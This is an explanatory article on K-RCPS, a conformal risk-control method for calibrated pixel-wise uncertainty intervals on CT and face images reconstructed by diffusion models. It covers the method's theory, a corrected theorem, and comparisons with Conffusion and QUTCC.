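# K-RCPS: Calibrated Uncertainty Intervals for Images Reconstructed by Diffusion Models

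## Background: reconstructed images and guarantees about their errors

K-RCPS is a statistical procedure that puts an interval around every pixel value in a reconstructed image and limits how many of the true values may fall outside their intervals. RCPS stands for risk-controlling prediction sets, and K is the number of groups into which the procedure divides the pixels. Teneggi, Tivnan and colleagues (2023), in *How to Trust Your Diffusion Model*, motivate it with the example of a radiologist looking at an abdominal computed tomography (CT) scan reconstructed by a diffusion model, which makes an image by removing noise in many small random steps. The radiologist sees a nodule or a blood vessel and has to decide whether it is really in the patient or was introduced by the reconstruction.

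Jeremias Sulam, one of the paper's two corresponding authors, is an assistant professor of biomedical engineering at Johns Hopkins University and works on machine learning for medical imaging. His co-authors, Jacopo Teneggi, Matthew Tivnan and J. Webster Stayman, were also at Johns Hopkins when the four published K-RCPS at the International Conference on Machine Learning in 2023.

### One noisy image, many true ones

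The paper's running example is denoising. The observed image y is the true image x (the ground truth) plus random Gaussian noise of known variance σ₀². A pixel with an observed brightness of 0.6 on a scale from 0 to 1 may have a true brightness of 0.5 or 0.8, because noise can raise or lower the value. In the CT tests of Teneggi and colleagues, the noise has a standard deviation of about 0.63 on that scale, so a single observed value rules out few true values. Knowing what abdomens generally look like narrows the possibilities, but many clean images could still have produced the same y.

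A conventional network returns one image, often close to the average of the candidates. A diffusion model instead draws candidates at random, ideally in proportion to their probability given y. This distribution is called the posterior, p(x|y).

To build such a model, researchers add noise of increasing strength to clean training images and train a network to estimate the score. The score is the gradient of the log-probability of images at a given noise level, which means that it points in the direction in which a noisy image becomes more probable most quickly. Sampling then runs the noising backwards. It starts from y and repeats a small step:

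x_{t−1} = x_t + g_t² [ s(x_t, t) + (y − x_t) / (σ₀² − σ_t²) ] Δt + g_t √Δt · z

Here s is the learned score, σ_t² is the noise variance at step t, g_t sets the size of the step, and z is fresh Gaussian noise. The score moves the image towards images that are likely given the training data, and the term with y − x_t pulls it towards the measurement. The two are added because, by Bayes' rule, the gradient of log p(x|y) is the gradient of log p(x) plus that of log p(y|x). Because z is new at every step, two runs on the same y produce different images, each of which is one sample.

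The network learned its score from finite data, so the samples follow a distribution that only approximates the posterior. Teneggi and colleagues assume nothing about how good the approximation is, so their guarantees hold even for a poor model.

### Hallucination

Where the measurement is weak, the learned score supplies the missing image content. *DM4CT* (2026), a benchmark of diffusion models for CT reconstruction, warns that it may "introduce content not grounded in the measurement data". Such content is usually called hallucination, though definitions differ. *On hallucinations in tomographic image reconstruction* (2020) uses the word for false structures that the measurements cannot stably support and that come from an imperfect prior (the method's assumptions about images). In *Hallucinations in medical devices* (2025), Granstedt, Kc and colleagues at the US Food and Drug Administration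 define a hallucination as an error that seems plausible to the reader of the image and can be harmful or benign for the task at hand. *Hallucination-Aware Diffusion Sampling for Inverse Problems via Robust Prior Updates* (2026) defines hallucinations by both cause and appearance, and excludes blur, missing texture and small pixel errors. A workable definition based on these is image content that looks like real structure, comes from the reconstruction procedure, and does not match the ground truth.

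Errors in reconstructed images are hard to detect when they look plausible. Granstedt and colleagues show a CT image in which an AI model, working from a quarter-resolution version, added two loops of bowel and some plaque-like features. These additions are evident only by comparison with a reference image made from complete data. They contrast these errors with the line artifacts of a conventional scan, which a reader can spot at once and trace to the machine's limited tilt. In a similar case, reported in *sFRC for assessing hallucinations in medical image restoration* (2026), an automated check flagged regions of a CT image that a model had reconstructed from only 36 views. A comparison with the full scan, made in consultation with a medical officer, confirmed bowel anomalies and spurious dark bands that were hard to see otherwise.

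The radiologist in the example has no reference image, so any assurance has to come from other scans for which reference images are available.

### Two questions about error

Teneggi and colleagues separate a radiologist's uncertainty into two questions. The first is where the next sample would fall if the model ran again on the same noisy scan, and the second is where the ground truth lies.

These questions can have very different answers. Suppose a model draws the same nonexistent nodule in every one of 128 samples. Because the samples agree closely, a narrow interval around them will very probably contain the next sample, but the ground truth lies outside it. This distinction matters when researchers use variance to detect hallucinations. *On Hallucinations in Inverse Problems* (2026) describes the practice of generating many reconstructions and treating high variance at a pixel as a sign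 of likely hallucination. High variance is a reasonable warning, but low variance is weak evidence of accuracy because it measures only how closely the samples agree.

### The next sample: an argument from ranks

Conformal prediction is a family of methods that use past errors to build intervals that contain the true value for the next sample at a guaranteed rate. Proving this guarantee takes very little mathematics, but the data must be exchangeable. *Theoretical Foundations of Conformal Prediction* (Angelopoulos, Barber and Bates, 2024) defines data as exchangeable if their joint distribution stays the same under every reordering. Independent draws from one source meet this condition.

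Suppose we run the diffusion model 128 times on one noisy image and sort the 128 values of one pixel. These values divide the brightness scale into 129 gaps. A 129th run uses the same procedure with fresh noise, so all 129 values are exchangeable, and the new value is equally likely to land in any of the gaps. There are 117 gaps between the 6th and 123rd sorted values, so the new value falls between those two with probability 117/129, or about 90.7%.

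The positions 6 and 123 come from a target of 90%, which permits a miss rate of α = 0.10. With m = 128 samples, the lower position is (m + 1)α/2 = 6.45, rounded down, and the upper is (m + 1)(1 − α/2) = 122.55, rounded up. Rounding outwards accounts for the extra 0.7 percentage points. Ties between values can only raise the probability.

The argument assumes only that the model's runs are independent, so the 90.7% figure also holds for a bad model, though its intervals are usually wider. The figure applies to each pixel separately. A CT slice of 512 × 512 has 262,144 pixels, and on average up to about 24,400 pixels of the next sample will fall outside their intervals. The figure is also an average over all 129 runs, so the interval from one particular set of 128 may contain the next sample's value somewhat more or less often.

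The ground truth did not come from the model, so it would be exchangeable with the model's 128 samples only if the model reproduced the posterior exactly, which nobody can assume. However, one patient's pair of noisy and true images can be exchangeable with other patients' pairs, and a guarantee about the ground truth has to start from that exchangeability.

### The ground truth: risk-controlling prediction sets

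*Distribution-Free, Risk-Controlling Prediction Sets* (Bates, Angelopoulos and colleagues, 2021) introduced the procedure that K-RCPS generalizes. It was designed for any predictor that outputs a set of possible answers. In one example, the set is a list of possible diagnoses for an MRI scan, and omitting a true stroke incurs a loss of 100, while omitting a true "normal" incurs a loss of 0.1. For a reconstructed image, the set consists of an interval of values for each pixel.

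The user needs a calibration set of n pairs of noisy and true images from outside the training data. Each noisy image comes with a starting interval [l, u] for every pixel, for instance from the sorted samples above. A single number λ widens every interval to [l − λ, u + λ], so the intervals are nested, with those for a larger λ containing those for a smaller one. The loss on an image is the fraction of ground-truth pixels outside their intervals, and it cannot rise as the intervals widen. The risk R(λ) is the expected loss on a new image.

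An interval from 0 to 1 around every pixel would bring the risk to zero and would be useless. The aim is the smallest λ that keeps the risk at or below a tolerance ε. The average loss on the calibration set, R̂(λ), estimates the risk, but a lucky calibration set can make it too low. Bates and colleagues therefore replace it with an upper confidence bound R̂⁺(λ), a number that for any fixed λ is at least as large as the true risk with probability 1 − δ or more. For losses between 0 and 1, Hoeffding's inequality gives a simple one:

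R̂⁺(λ) = R̂(λ) + √( log(1/δ) / 2n )

The search starts at a very large λ, where the intervals are wide and the bound is low. It reduces λ in small steps, recomputing the bound each time, and stops at the last λ before the bound exceeds ε.

The search checks many values of λ, but the bound is only reliable at each one separately. The guarantee still holds because the loss is monotone. Let λ* be the width at which the true risk equals ε, and suppose the search ends at a λ whose true risk is above ε. Then this λ is below λ*, so the search passed λ* on the way down, and the bound at λ* was below ε, the true risk there. The bound fails at this one fixed value with probability at most δ, so the probability that the search ends at a λ whose true risk is above ε is also at most δ.

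The size of the safety margin depends on the bound. With 512 calibration pairs and δ = 0.10, Hoeffding's margin is about 4.7 percentage points. For a tolerance of 10%, the observed loss on the calibration set must therefore stay below about 5.3%. For a tolerance of 5%, it must stay below about 0.3%, which would force very wide intervals. Bates and colleagues present this bound only as an illustration and recommend a sharper one, due to Waudby-Smith and Ramdas, that adapts to the variance of the losses.

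The guarantee means that if a hundred hospitals each calibrated on their own draw of pairs with δ = 0.10, on average at least 90 would get a λ for which the expected fraction of missed pixels over future patients is at most ε. The fraction missed in an individual patient's scan can still exceed ε. The calibration pairs and future scans must come from the same distribution, but the model's training data can come from a different one.

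### High probability or on average

A later procedure gives a different kind of promise. Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues (2022), in *Conformal Risk Control*, choose the smallest λ for which

n/(n + 1) · R̂(λ) + 1/(n + 1) ≤ ε

The term 1/(n + 1) covers the worst case, in which every pixel of the unseen test image falls outside its interval. By exchangeability, the test image's loss is equally likely to be any of the n + 1 losses, so its expected value is their average, which the inequality keeps at or below ε. This argument needs no confidence bound, so with 512 pairs and a tolerance of 5%, the observed loss can be as high as 4.8%, compared with 0.3% under Hoeffding's bound.

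This procedure, called CRC, is less demanding because it guarantees less about any one calibration. Its guarantee averages over the calibration data as well as the test image, so some calibration sets may yield a λ whose risk is above ε, with no limit on how often. *Foundations of Reliable Inference* (2026) argues that safety-critical uses such as medical image analysis therefore need a high-probability guarantee, and *Uncertainty Quantification and Data Efficiency in AI* (2025) also suggests that such a guarantee may be more relevant in practice. The argument is persuasive for a hospital that calibrates once and then reads thousands of scans with the same λ, because an average over calibrations it will never run is of little use to it.

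RCPS can produce sets that are only modestly larger than those from CRC. In a simulation with three groups of data, *Group-Conditional Conformal Risk Control* (2026) calibrated each group separately and obtained an average set size of 2.39 with RCPS and 2.22 with CRC, a difference of about 8%. RCPS is not stronger than CRC in every respect, since it does not limit the risk in the fraction δ of calibrations that fail.

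The 2023 paper is subtitled "A Convex Optimization Approach to Conformal Risk Control", but its main theorem gives an RCPS guarantee, with a tolerance ε and a failure probability δ. Teneggi and colleagues use "conformal risk control" as an umbrella term and credit Bates and colleagues with the first such procedure. In *Conformal Risk Control for Semantic Uncertainty Quantification in Computed Tomography*, Teneggi, Stayman and Sulam (2025) later pointed out that the method, which widens the intervals for different groups of pixels by different amounts, also works with CRC.

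## How K-RCPS builds and widens the intervals

K-RCPS first builds an interval for every pixel from repeated runs of the diffusion model on one noisy image. This step needs no ground truth. K-RCPS then uses the calibration set to widen the intervals until they limit the error against the ground truth.

### Stage one: intervals from the model's samples

For one noisy image, the user draws m samples and treats each pixel separately. Lemma 3.2 of Teneggi and colleagues takes two of the m sorted values as the ends of the interval at pixel j:

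l̂_j = the value at position ⌊(m + 1)α/2⌋

û_j = the value at position ⌈(m + 1)(1 − α/2)⌉

The brackets mean rounding down and rounding up. By the rank argument, the next sample's value at pixel j falls between l̂_j and û_j with probability at least 1 − α. In the CT tests, α is 0.20 and m is 128, so the endpoints are the 12th and 117th values and the probability is 105/129, or 81.4%.

Teneggi and colleagues call these quantiles "calibrated" because the formulas include a small correction. For α = 0.10, the ordinary 5% and 95% quantiles of 128 values are the 7th and 122nd, and the next sample falls between them only 89.1% of the time. The correction selects the 6th and 123rd instead, which raises this to 90.7%. With fewer than 19 samples, the lower endpoint must be below the smallest sample and the upper endpoint above the largest, so the interval has to span the whole brightness scale, which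 makes it valid but useless.

This stage requires no retraining, and the diffusion model's runs can go in parallel. However, every calibration image needs its own starting intervals. With 512 calibration images and 128 samples for each, the model must run 65,536 times before the first patient's scan can be processed, and 128 more times for each new scan. Teneggi and colleagues reply that people who use diffusion models usually draw several samples anyway. That is a reasonable defense of the extra runs for a new scan, but a weaker one for those on the calibration set.

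The lemma guarantees coverage for each pixel separately, not for the whole image. If 100 pixels varied independently, all of them would fall inside their 90.7% intervals only about 6 times in 100,000. Neighbouring pixels in a real image tend to vary together, which makes joint coverage more likely, but the lemma sets no minimum for it.

The lemma also covers only the model's samples, so it doesn't account for errors that the model repeats every time, like the nonexistent nodule. The second stage accounts for these errors using images whose ground truth is known.

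### Why a single λ wastes width

RCPS extends both ends of every interval by the same λ, so the mean interval length grows by 2λ. When the errors are concentrated in part of the image, this makes the intervals elsewhere wider than necessary.

Suppose an image has 100 pixels, and the starting interval always contains the true value at 80 of them. At the other 20, the true value lies outside the interval by a distance spread evenly between 0 and 0.4. The user sets ε = 0.05, so on average 5 true values may lie outside their intervals. If we ignore the confidence margin, λ = 0.3 is enough, because it brings three quarters of the 20 values inside and leaves 5 outside.

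Applying this λ to all 100 pixels adds 0.6 to the mean interval length, while applying it only to the 20 difficult pixels adds 0.6 × 20/100 = 0.12. The risk is the same in both cases because the other 80 pixels did not need wider intervals.

Teneggi and colleagues make the same point with two normally distributed features, each with a starting interval from −1 to 1. When both distributions are centred on their intervals, widening both intervals equally is best. In general, though, getting the shortest intervals may require a different λ for each feature.

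K-RCPS therefore sorts the pixels into K groups and chooses one λ per group. The same reasoning would justify a separate λ for every pixel, but a few hundred calibration images provide little information about any one pixel.

### Splitting the data and forming the groups

Algorithm 1 in the paper first splits the calibration set in two. It uses one part, the optimization set, to choose the groups and how much to widen each group's intervals relative to the others. It uses the other part only in the final step, which provides the guarantee. In the tests, the optimization set had 128 or 256 images.

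For each pixel position, the algorithm computes how often the ground truth in the optimization set falls outside the starting interval. It ranks the positions by this error rate and splits the ranking into K groups of about equal size. The tests used K = 4, 8 and 32. Users can also supply another grouping, as long as each pixel belongs to exactly one group.

K-RCPS assigns each pixel position to a group, so the pixel in row 200 and column 300 belongs to the same group in every image. In their 2025 paper, Teneggi and colleagues noted that this suits aligned face photographs better than CT scans, in which the anatomy varies.

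### A loss suited to optimization

The next step is to find the K widenings that add the least length while keeping the error on the optimization set at or below ε. This is difficult because, as an interval widens, a pixel's loss stays at 1 until the interval reaches the true value, and then drops to 0. The loss therefore doesn't show a solver searching for a better λ whether it is close to the drop. The problem is also not convex. In a convex problem, every local minimum is also a global one, so standard software can reliably find the best solution.

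Teneggi and colleagues replace the 0–1 loss with a convex function, ℓ^γ, that is never smaller. For pixel j with true value x_j, it is

ℓ^γ_j = max( 0, 2(1 + q)/I_j · |x_j − c_j| − q ), with q = γ/(1 − γ)

Here c_j is the midpoint of the interval, I_j = û_j − l̂_j + 2λ_j is its length after widening, and γ is a setting between 0 and 1. The loss on an image is the average over its pixels. The formula is easier to read with r_j, the distance of the true value from the midpoint divided by half the interval's length, so that r_j = 1 at either end. It then becomes

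ℓ^γ_j = max( 0, (r_j − γ)/(1 − γ) )

The loss is zero from the center of the interval to a fraction γ of the way to either edge. It then rises linearly, reaching 1 at the edge and continuing to rise outside. For an interval from 0.4 to 0.6 with γ = 0.5, a true value between 0.45 and 0.55 has a loss of 0, one at 0.575 has a loss of 0.5, and one at 0.7 has a loss of 3. Raising γ to 0.9 widens the zero-loss range to 0.41 to 0.59 but increases the loss at 0.7 to 11.

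A low γ therefore penalizes many pixels that are safely inside their intervals, while a high γ penalizes each miss very heavily. Either can make the intervals wider than necessary. Teneggi and colleagues solve the problem for 16 values of γ between 0.3 and 0.7 and keep the one that gives the shortest intervals.

The function is convex in λ_j, which appears only in the denominator. A positive constant divided by a growing length is convex, and it stays convex after subtracting q and replacing negative values with zero.

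### Solving for K widenings

With this loss, the optimization problem is

minimize n₁λ₁ + … + n_Kλ_K, subject to an average ℓ^γ of at most ε on the optimization set

where n_k is the number of pixels in group k. Multiplied by 2 and divided by the total number of pixels, the sum is the increase in mean interval length. In the 100-pixel example it is 80λ₁ + 20λ₂, and the best choice under the original 0–1 loss is λ₁ = 0 and λ₂ = 0.3.

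The problem has only K unknowns, but each pixel of each optimization image adds a term to the constraint. For 128 CT slices, that is about 34 million terms. Teneggi and colleagues therefore use only 50 or 100 pixels, drawn at random from all the groups, which reduces the solving time to less than a second.

The solution is called the anchor. It has no guarantee yet, because it comes from a small selection of pixels and the constraint has no confidence margin. It is used to set the differences between the groups.

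### Shifting all the widenings together

The last step runs the RCPS search, with the original 0–1 loss, on the calibration data not yet used. The search starts from the anchor plus a large number and repeatedly lowers all K widenings by the same small amount, which preserves the anchor's differences between groups.

K-RCPS sets any widening that would be negative to zero, so the final intervals always contain the intervals from stage one. The guarantee about the next sample therefore still holds, along with the new guarantee about the ground truth.

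The 100-pixel example shows how the result depends on the anchor. Suppose the solver returns widenings of 0.02 for the 80 easy pixels and 0.38 for the 20 difficult ones, which is a little too wide. Lowering both by 0.08 takes the easy group to zero and the difficult group to 0.30, which is the best solution. If the solver instead returns 0 and 0.2, 10% of the pixels are left outside their intervals. Both widenings must then rise by 0.1, to 0.1 and 0.3, and the mean length grows by 0.28. That is more than twice the best value of 0.12, but less than half the 0.6 that RCPS adds.

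The risk is 5% in both cases. Teneggi and colleagues (2025) describe the anchor in K-CRC, the version with an average guarantee, as arbitrary but say it should minimize the mean interval length.

### What splitting the data costs

Images used for the anchor are left out of the final step, which loosens the confidence bound. In the CT experiments, the calibration set had 512 images and the tolerance was 5%. Setting aside 128 images for the anchor leaves 384. At δ = 0.10, Hoeffding's margin is √(log(10)/768), or about 0.055. This exceeds the 5% tolerance, so even intervals that missed no pixel in any of the 384 images would fail the test.

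The method therefore needs a tighter bound. One candidate is the Hoeffding–Bentkus bound, which Bates and colleagues built from a sharper form of Hoeffding's inequality and an inequality by Bentkus that compares the loss with a binomial variable. Unlike the simple Hoeffding margin, which is the same whatever the observed loss, its margin shrinks when the observed loss is small, because losses that average near zero can't vary much. With no misses in 384 images, the upper bound on the risk is 0.6%.

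The table gives the largest average loss on the remaining images for which each bound still certifies a risk of 5% at δ = 0.10.

| Images left for the final step | Simple Hoeffding | Hoeffding–Bentkus |
|---|---|---|
| 512 (no split) | 0.3% | 3.1% |
| 384 | impossible | 2.9% |
| 256 | impossible | 2.4% |

Under Hoeffding–Bentkus, setting aside 128 images costs only about 0.2 percentage points, which good grouping can easily recover.

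Teneggi and colleagues do not say which bound they used in their image tests, but it was very probably Hoeffding–Bentkus. They use that bound in their two-feature illustration and in the usage example given with the official code (Teneggi, Tivnan and colleagues, 2023, *k rcps*). The simple Hoeffding bound could not have certified the CT results.

The Hoeffding–Bentkus bound may not have been the best choice. Bates and colleagues found it nearly tight when the loss on each image is either 0 or 1, but potentially very loose otherwise, because it doesn't account for how much the loss varies. The loss here is the fraction of missed pixels in an image, which can take many values between 0 and 1, so the Waudby-Smith–Ramdas bound that they recommend might have allowed shorter intervals from the same images. They also estimate that about 1,000 calibration points are enough for a tolerance of 10%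 and a few thousand for 1%, so 384 images is a small number for a tolerance of 5%.

### Theorem 3.3 and its correction

In the final step, K-RCPS considers a line of possible widenings, defined by a fixed anchor and a fixed direction in which no widening decreases. It selects the smallest widenings on this line for which the confidence bound is below ε, both there and at every larger point. Theorem 3.3 guarantees that, with probability at least 1 − δ, the resulting intervals have risk at most ε. No shorter intervals on the line meet the same condition on the bound.

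The proof reduces the problem to ordinary RCPS. A single number describes the position on the line, and moving along the line widens some intervals and narrows none, so the risk never rises. The argument for a single λ therefore applies, and the bound is needed only at the point on the line where the true risk equals ε. Setting negative widenings to zero bends the line, but the argument still holds because the path is still fixed and the intervals along it are still nested.

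This is also why the algorithm has to split the data. If the anchor came from the same images as the bound, the line would depend on those images, and so would the point where the risk equals ε. A bound that is reliable at a point chosen beforehand may fail at a point chosen with the data used to compute the bound. *Learn then Test* (Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues, 2022) gives the general rule that a procedure can test many settings in sequence without a stricter threshold for each, provided that it stops at the first failure and that the order was chosen without looking at the calibration data. The paper suggests learning the order from a separate part of the data, as K-RCPS does.

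In the 2023 conference version of the paper, Teneggi and colleagues claimed in Theorem 3.3 that choosing the shortest intervals among all possible widenings, not just those on one line, controlled the risk. They later corrected the theorem in an appendix to a revised version.

The case of two groups shows what was wrong. Each pair (λ₁, λ₂) is a point in a plane, and the pairs with a true risk of exactly ε typically form a curve. A search along a fixed line crosses this curve at one point, where the bound fails with probability at most δ. A search over the whole plane can cross the curve anywhere, and is more likely to cross where the calibration images happen to make the risk look low. The chance that the bound fails somewhere along the curve can be much greater than δ.

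The wider claim would need a bound that holds for all widenings at once. The Bonferroni correction provides a simple one by dividing δ by the number of candidates. With four groups and 100 possible widenings for each, there are 100 million candidate combinations, and the correction raises Hoeffding's margin on 384 images from 5.5 to 16.4 percentage points.

Teneggi and colleagues call the error a typo and say it affects neither the procedure nor the results. They are right about the procedure, because Algorithm 1 always searched along a single line chosen using the optimization set. But "typo" understates the change to the theorem, which originally guaranteed the shortest intervals overall and no longer does.

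The abstract of Teneggi and colleagues' conference paper describes the approach as "provably minimizing the mean interval length". After the correction, this is true in a narrower sense. The final intervals are the shortest on their line that pass the test, and the anchor is the best solution to the convex problem for the chosen groups, γ and pixels. Other intervals that keep the risk at or below ε could still be shorter.

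RCPS is the special case of K-RCPS in which the anchor is zero for every group, and it also finds the shortest intervals on its own line, so the minimization in the theorem gives K-RCPS no advantage over it. K-RCPS produces shorter intervals only if its anchor defines a better line and the improvement outweighs the loss of the images used to find the anchor. If all the groups need the same widening, the anchor doesn't help, and splitting the images makes the intervals slightly longer. How much K-RCPS shortens the intervals in practice therefore depends on how unevenly a model's errors are spread over real images.

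## Tests on face photographs and abdominal CT scans

Teneggi and colleagues tested K-RCPS on two public image datasets. CelebA contains more than 200,000 celebrity photographs, which they cropped to 128 × 128 pixels. AbdomenCT-1K contains more than 1,000 abdominal CT scans from six older datasets, with over 200,000 slices of 512 × 512 pixels. They added Gaussian noise to both sets of images and used a diffusion model to remove it.

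In the CT test, the researchers added noise to finished images and did not reconstruct scans from raw scanner data. A scanner measures how strongly the body absorbs X-rays along many lines, and software computes the image from these measurements. In a real low-dose scan, the noise passes through this computation, so it is correlated between neighbouring pixels and can form streaks, whereas the simulated noise was independent at every pixel. The ground truth was the original clinical image, including any noise and artifacts it already had. A hospital that wanted the guarantee for its own low-dose scans would need to calibrate again on pairs of images with the kind of noise found in those scans.

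The tolerance ε was 10% for faces and 5% for CT, which allows an average of about 1,640 missed pixels in a face and 13,100 in a CT slice. The failure probability δ was 0.10 for both. The calibration sets had 640 faces and 512 CT slices, and the model drew 128 samples for each image. The researchers repeated the calibration on 20 random splits of the data and measured the results on 128 other images each time.

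### The rival intervals

K-RCPS can widen any starting intervals, not only the calibrated quantiles of a diffusion model's samples. The tests included four alternatives.

Quantile regression trains a network to output the two ends of each interval directly. For the upper end of a 90% interval, the training loss penalizes a prediction that is too low 19 times as heavily as one that is too high by the same amount. This pushes the prediction up until the true value exceeds it only about 5% of the time. *Image-to-Image Regression with Distribution-Free Uncertainty Quantification and Applications in Imaging* (Angelopoulos, Kohli and colleagues, 2022) combined this technique with RCPS. On microscopy and MRI images, the combination gave shorter intervals than three other ways of estimating uncertainty.

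MC-Dropout runs a network many times, switching off a random selection of its units each time, and bases the interval on the spread of the outputs. Teneggi and colleagues used 128 runs.

Horwitz and Hoshen (2022) introduced Conffusion in *Confidence Intervals for Diffusion Models*. Conffusion fine-tunes a diffusion model with the quantile-regression loss so that it outputs both ends of every interval in a single pass. They also tried intervals based on 200 samples per image. These were shorter than those from ordinary quantile regression, but each image required thousands of passes through the network.

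The last alternative, uncalibrated quantiles, uses the same 128 diffusion samples as K-RCPS but omits the small correction that guarantees coverage of the next sample.

After calibration with RCPS or K-RCPS, all of these intervals have the same guarantee about the ground truth. The measured risks were consistent with this guarantee for every combination tested. However, twenty splits are a weak check of a 90% success rate, so the proof is better evidence for the guarantee than these measurements. A procedure that failed 20% of the time would still have about a one in five chance of failing in at most two of 20 independent splits.

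### The flaw in Conffusion's written formula

RCPS requires nested intervals. Horwitz and Hoshen multiply both ends of the interval by λ, which breaks this rule. For example, if the starting interval runs from 0.4 to 0.6 and the true value is 0.5, setting λ = 1.5 changes the interval to 0.6 to 0.9, which no longer contains the true value. The loss can therefore rise as λ grows, and the proof behind RCPS fails.

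Teneggi and colleagues noticed that Conffusion's released code uses a different formula, which divides the lower end by λ and multiplies only the upper end. The same interval then becomes 0.27 to 0.9, which contains the original. They tested this version, so the error in the written formula did not put Conffusion at a disadvantage. They also tested an additive version, which moves both ends outward by λ, as K-RCPS does.

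The multiplicative version can still make intervals wider than necessary. If an interval runs from 0.4 to 0.6 and the true value is 0.1, λ has to reach 4 before the lower end falls to 0.1. By then, the upper end has passed the top of the brightness scale. Teneggi and colleagues attribute Conffusion's poor result on faces to lower ends that fall this slowly.

### Results

The table gives the mean interval length over the 20 splits. For CT, a length of 1 is the full brightness range. The researchers scaled the face images differently for training, so the two columns are not directly comparable.

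| Starting intervals | Calibration | Faces | CT |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quantile regression | RCPS | 0.4843 | 0.2943 |
| MC-Dropout | RCPS | 0.6314 | 0.2810 |
| Conffusion, multiplicative | RCPS | 0.6949 | 0.1126 |
| Conffusion, additive | RCPS | 0.3314 | 0.1164 |
| Conffusion, additive | K-RCPS | 0.3131 | 0.1136 |
| Uncalibrated quantiles | RCPS | 0.2688 | 0.1518 |
| Uncalibrated quantiles | K-RCPS | 0.2523 | 0.1374 |
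| Calibrated quantiles | RCPS | 0.2762 | 0.1506 |
| Calibrated quantiles | K-RCPS | 0.2644 | 0.1369 |

With calibrated quantiles, K-RCPS shortened the intervals by about 4% on faces and 9% on CT, even though it had fewer images left for the final step. The gain on CT is far larger than the variation between splits (about 0.0015), while the gain on faces is about twice the variation.

These percentages refer to the total length, including the starting intervals, which K-RCPS never shortens. It must therefore have cut the added width by a larger percentage. The larger gain on CT may come from the empty space around the patient. This black background is easy to reconstruct, but a single λ widens the intervals there as much as anywhere else. A face fills most of its photograph, so there is less background where K-RCPS can reduce the added width.

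Uncalibrated quantiles gave shorter intervals on faces (0.2523 against 0.2644) and intervals of practically the same length on CT. The guarantee about the next sample therefore made the face intervals about 5% longer. A user who cares only about the ground truth has no reason to accept the extra length.

### Conffusion's shorter intervals on CT

On CT, Conffusion's best interval length was 0.1126, about 18% below the 0.1369 of K-RCPS with calibrated quantiles. Teneggi and colleagues argue that Conffusion's intervals provide no guarantee for samples from the original diffusion model, because they come from a fine-tuned model.

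This is correct, and it matters to a radiologist looking at one of those samples, because the value displayed at a pixel could lie outside Conffusion's interval and nothing limits how often this happens. But the reply does not help a reader who only wants to know where the ground truth lies. Both methods give that reader the same guarantee, and on CT scans, Conffusion does so with shorter intervals and one pass per image instead of 128 samples. It does require extra fine-tuning, for which Teneggi and colleagues used 1,000 additional images.

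K-RCPS can also set how much Conffusion's intervals are widened, so the result does not count against it as a calibration method. Using it this way made the additive version's intervals about 6% shorter on faces and 2% shorter on CT. On faces, Conffusion's best intervals were 18% longer than those of K-RCPS with calibrated quantiles, so Conffusion is not always the better starting point.

### What the lengths mean in a CT scan

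Radiologists measure CT brightness in Hounsfield units (HU), a scale on which water is 0 and air is −1,000. The tests used a standard abdominal window 400 HU wide, from −160 to 240. The mean K-RCPS interval of 0.1369 is therefore about 55 HU wide. RCPS intervals average 60 HU and Conffusion intervals 45 HU. The added noise had a standard deviation of about 250 HU, so the model recovered a lot of information.

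Even so, 55 HU is wide compared with the differences between soft tissues. The University of Iowa's *Determination of Anatomic Density of Structures and Fatty Infiltration* puts most soft tissue between 20 and 60 HU, a range of 40 HU. According to *Diagnosis and Evaluation of Nonalcoholic Fatty Liver Disease*, a normal spleen is about 8 to 10 HU darker than the liver. An interval of average width centred on the liver's value would include the spleen's.

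Fat is easier to distinguish from blood. The medical reference StatPearls lists fat at about −50 HU and blood at 30 to 45 HU, so an interval of average width centred on either one would exclude the other.

An interval of average width around a liver tissue value may or may not include a lesion's value. In a 3D-printed liver model described in *The Proceedings of the 19th International Cancer Imaging Society Meeting*, the simulated liver tissue measured 80 to 120 HU and the lesions 0 to 60 HU. An interval of average width centred on 100 HU would exclude a lesion at 40 HU, but one centred on 80 HU would include a lesion at 60 HU.

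Radiologists rarely rely on a single pixel for such measurements. For example, *Pancreatic Steatosis in Patients with Pheochromocytoma and Paraganglioma* (2026) uses a difference of more than 10 HU between spleen and liver, measured over several regions of each organ, to diagnose fatty liver. Averaging over a region cancels much of the random error, so the uncertainty of a regional average can be far below 55 HU. However, the pixel intervals alone don't determine this uncertainty, because the model's errors may be in the same direction at every pixel of the region.

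The 55 HU figure is also an average over the whole slice. If the intervals in the background are narrow, as seems likely, the intervals inside the body must be wider than 55 HU on average.

### The choice of settings

K-RCPS has several settings that RCPS lacks. Teneggi and colleagues tried 12 combinations of the size of the optimization set, the number of pixels in the convex problem, and K. They reported the best one, so the table shows what K-RCPS achieves when well tuned.

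Luck in picking the best of 12 probably explains little of the gain. If all 12 were equally good and the splits were independent, the best would typically have intervals on faces that averaged about 0.002 shorter than the rest, while K-RCPS shortened them by 0.012.

The search matters more for users who copy it. A hospital that ran all 12 combinations on its calibration set and kept the one with the shortest intervals would lose the guarantee at δ = 0.10. The original Theorem 3.3 has the same problem. The hospital could avoid it by choosing the settings on separate images or by running each combination with δ/12. Teneggi and colleagues published 6.6 GB of files, including the trained models, so that others can repeat the experiments.

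### "State of the art" and later methods

In 2023, Teneggi and colleagues described their results as state of the art, writing that K-RCPS gave the shortest intervals among methods that guarantee both coverage of the next sample and control of the risk. Only the methods with calibrated quantiles offer both guarantees, so this comparison was between the last two rows of the table. If only risk control is required, Conffusion gave shorter intervals than K-RCPS on the CT scans.

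Some later medical work still uses a single λ. *Segmentation-Guided CT Synthesis with Pixel-Wise Conformal Uncertainty Bounds* (2025) takes its starting intervals from diffusion samples and widens them all equally with CRC.

*QUTCC Quantile Uncertainty Training and Conformal Calibration for Imaging Inverse Problems* (Ye, Li and colleagues, 2025) directly compares a newer method, QUTCC, with K-RCPS. QUTCC trains one network that can output any quantile. Calibration changes which quantiles are used instead of adding a fixed width. For example, if the intervals between the 5% and 95% quantiles miss too many pixels, calibration might switch to the 3% and 97% quantiles. The resulting change in width differs from pixel to pixel and, unlike the widenings in K-RCPS, depends on the content of each image.

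The next table gives the mean interval length in the tests, with the share of missed pixels in parentheses. The target share was 10%. The "single factor" column gives results for quantile regression with one λ that multiplies every interval.

| Task | Single factor | K-RCPS (K = 2) | QUTCC |
|---|---|---|---|
| MRI | 0.1096 (9.8%) | 0.1084 (10.3%) | 0.1083 (9.9%) |
| Phase microscopy | 0.065 (10.0%) | 0.067 (9.2%) | 0.063 (9.8%) |
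| Gaussian noise | 0.063 (9.4%) | 0.060 (10.3%) | 0.059 (9.0%) |
| Poisson noise | 0.047 (4.9%) | 0.047 (4.5%) | 0.040 (9.3%) |
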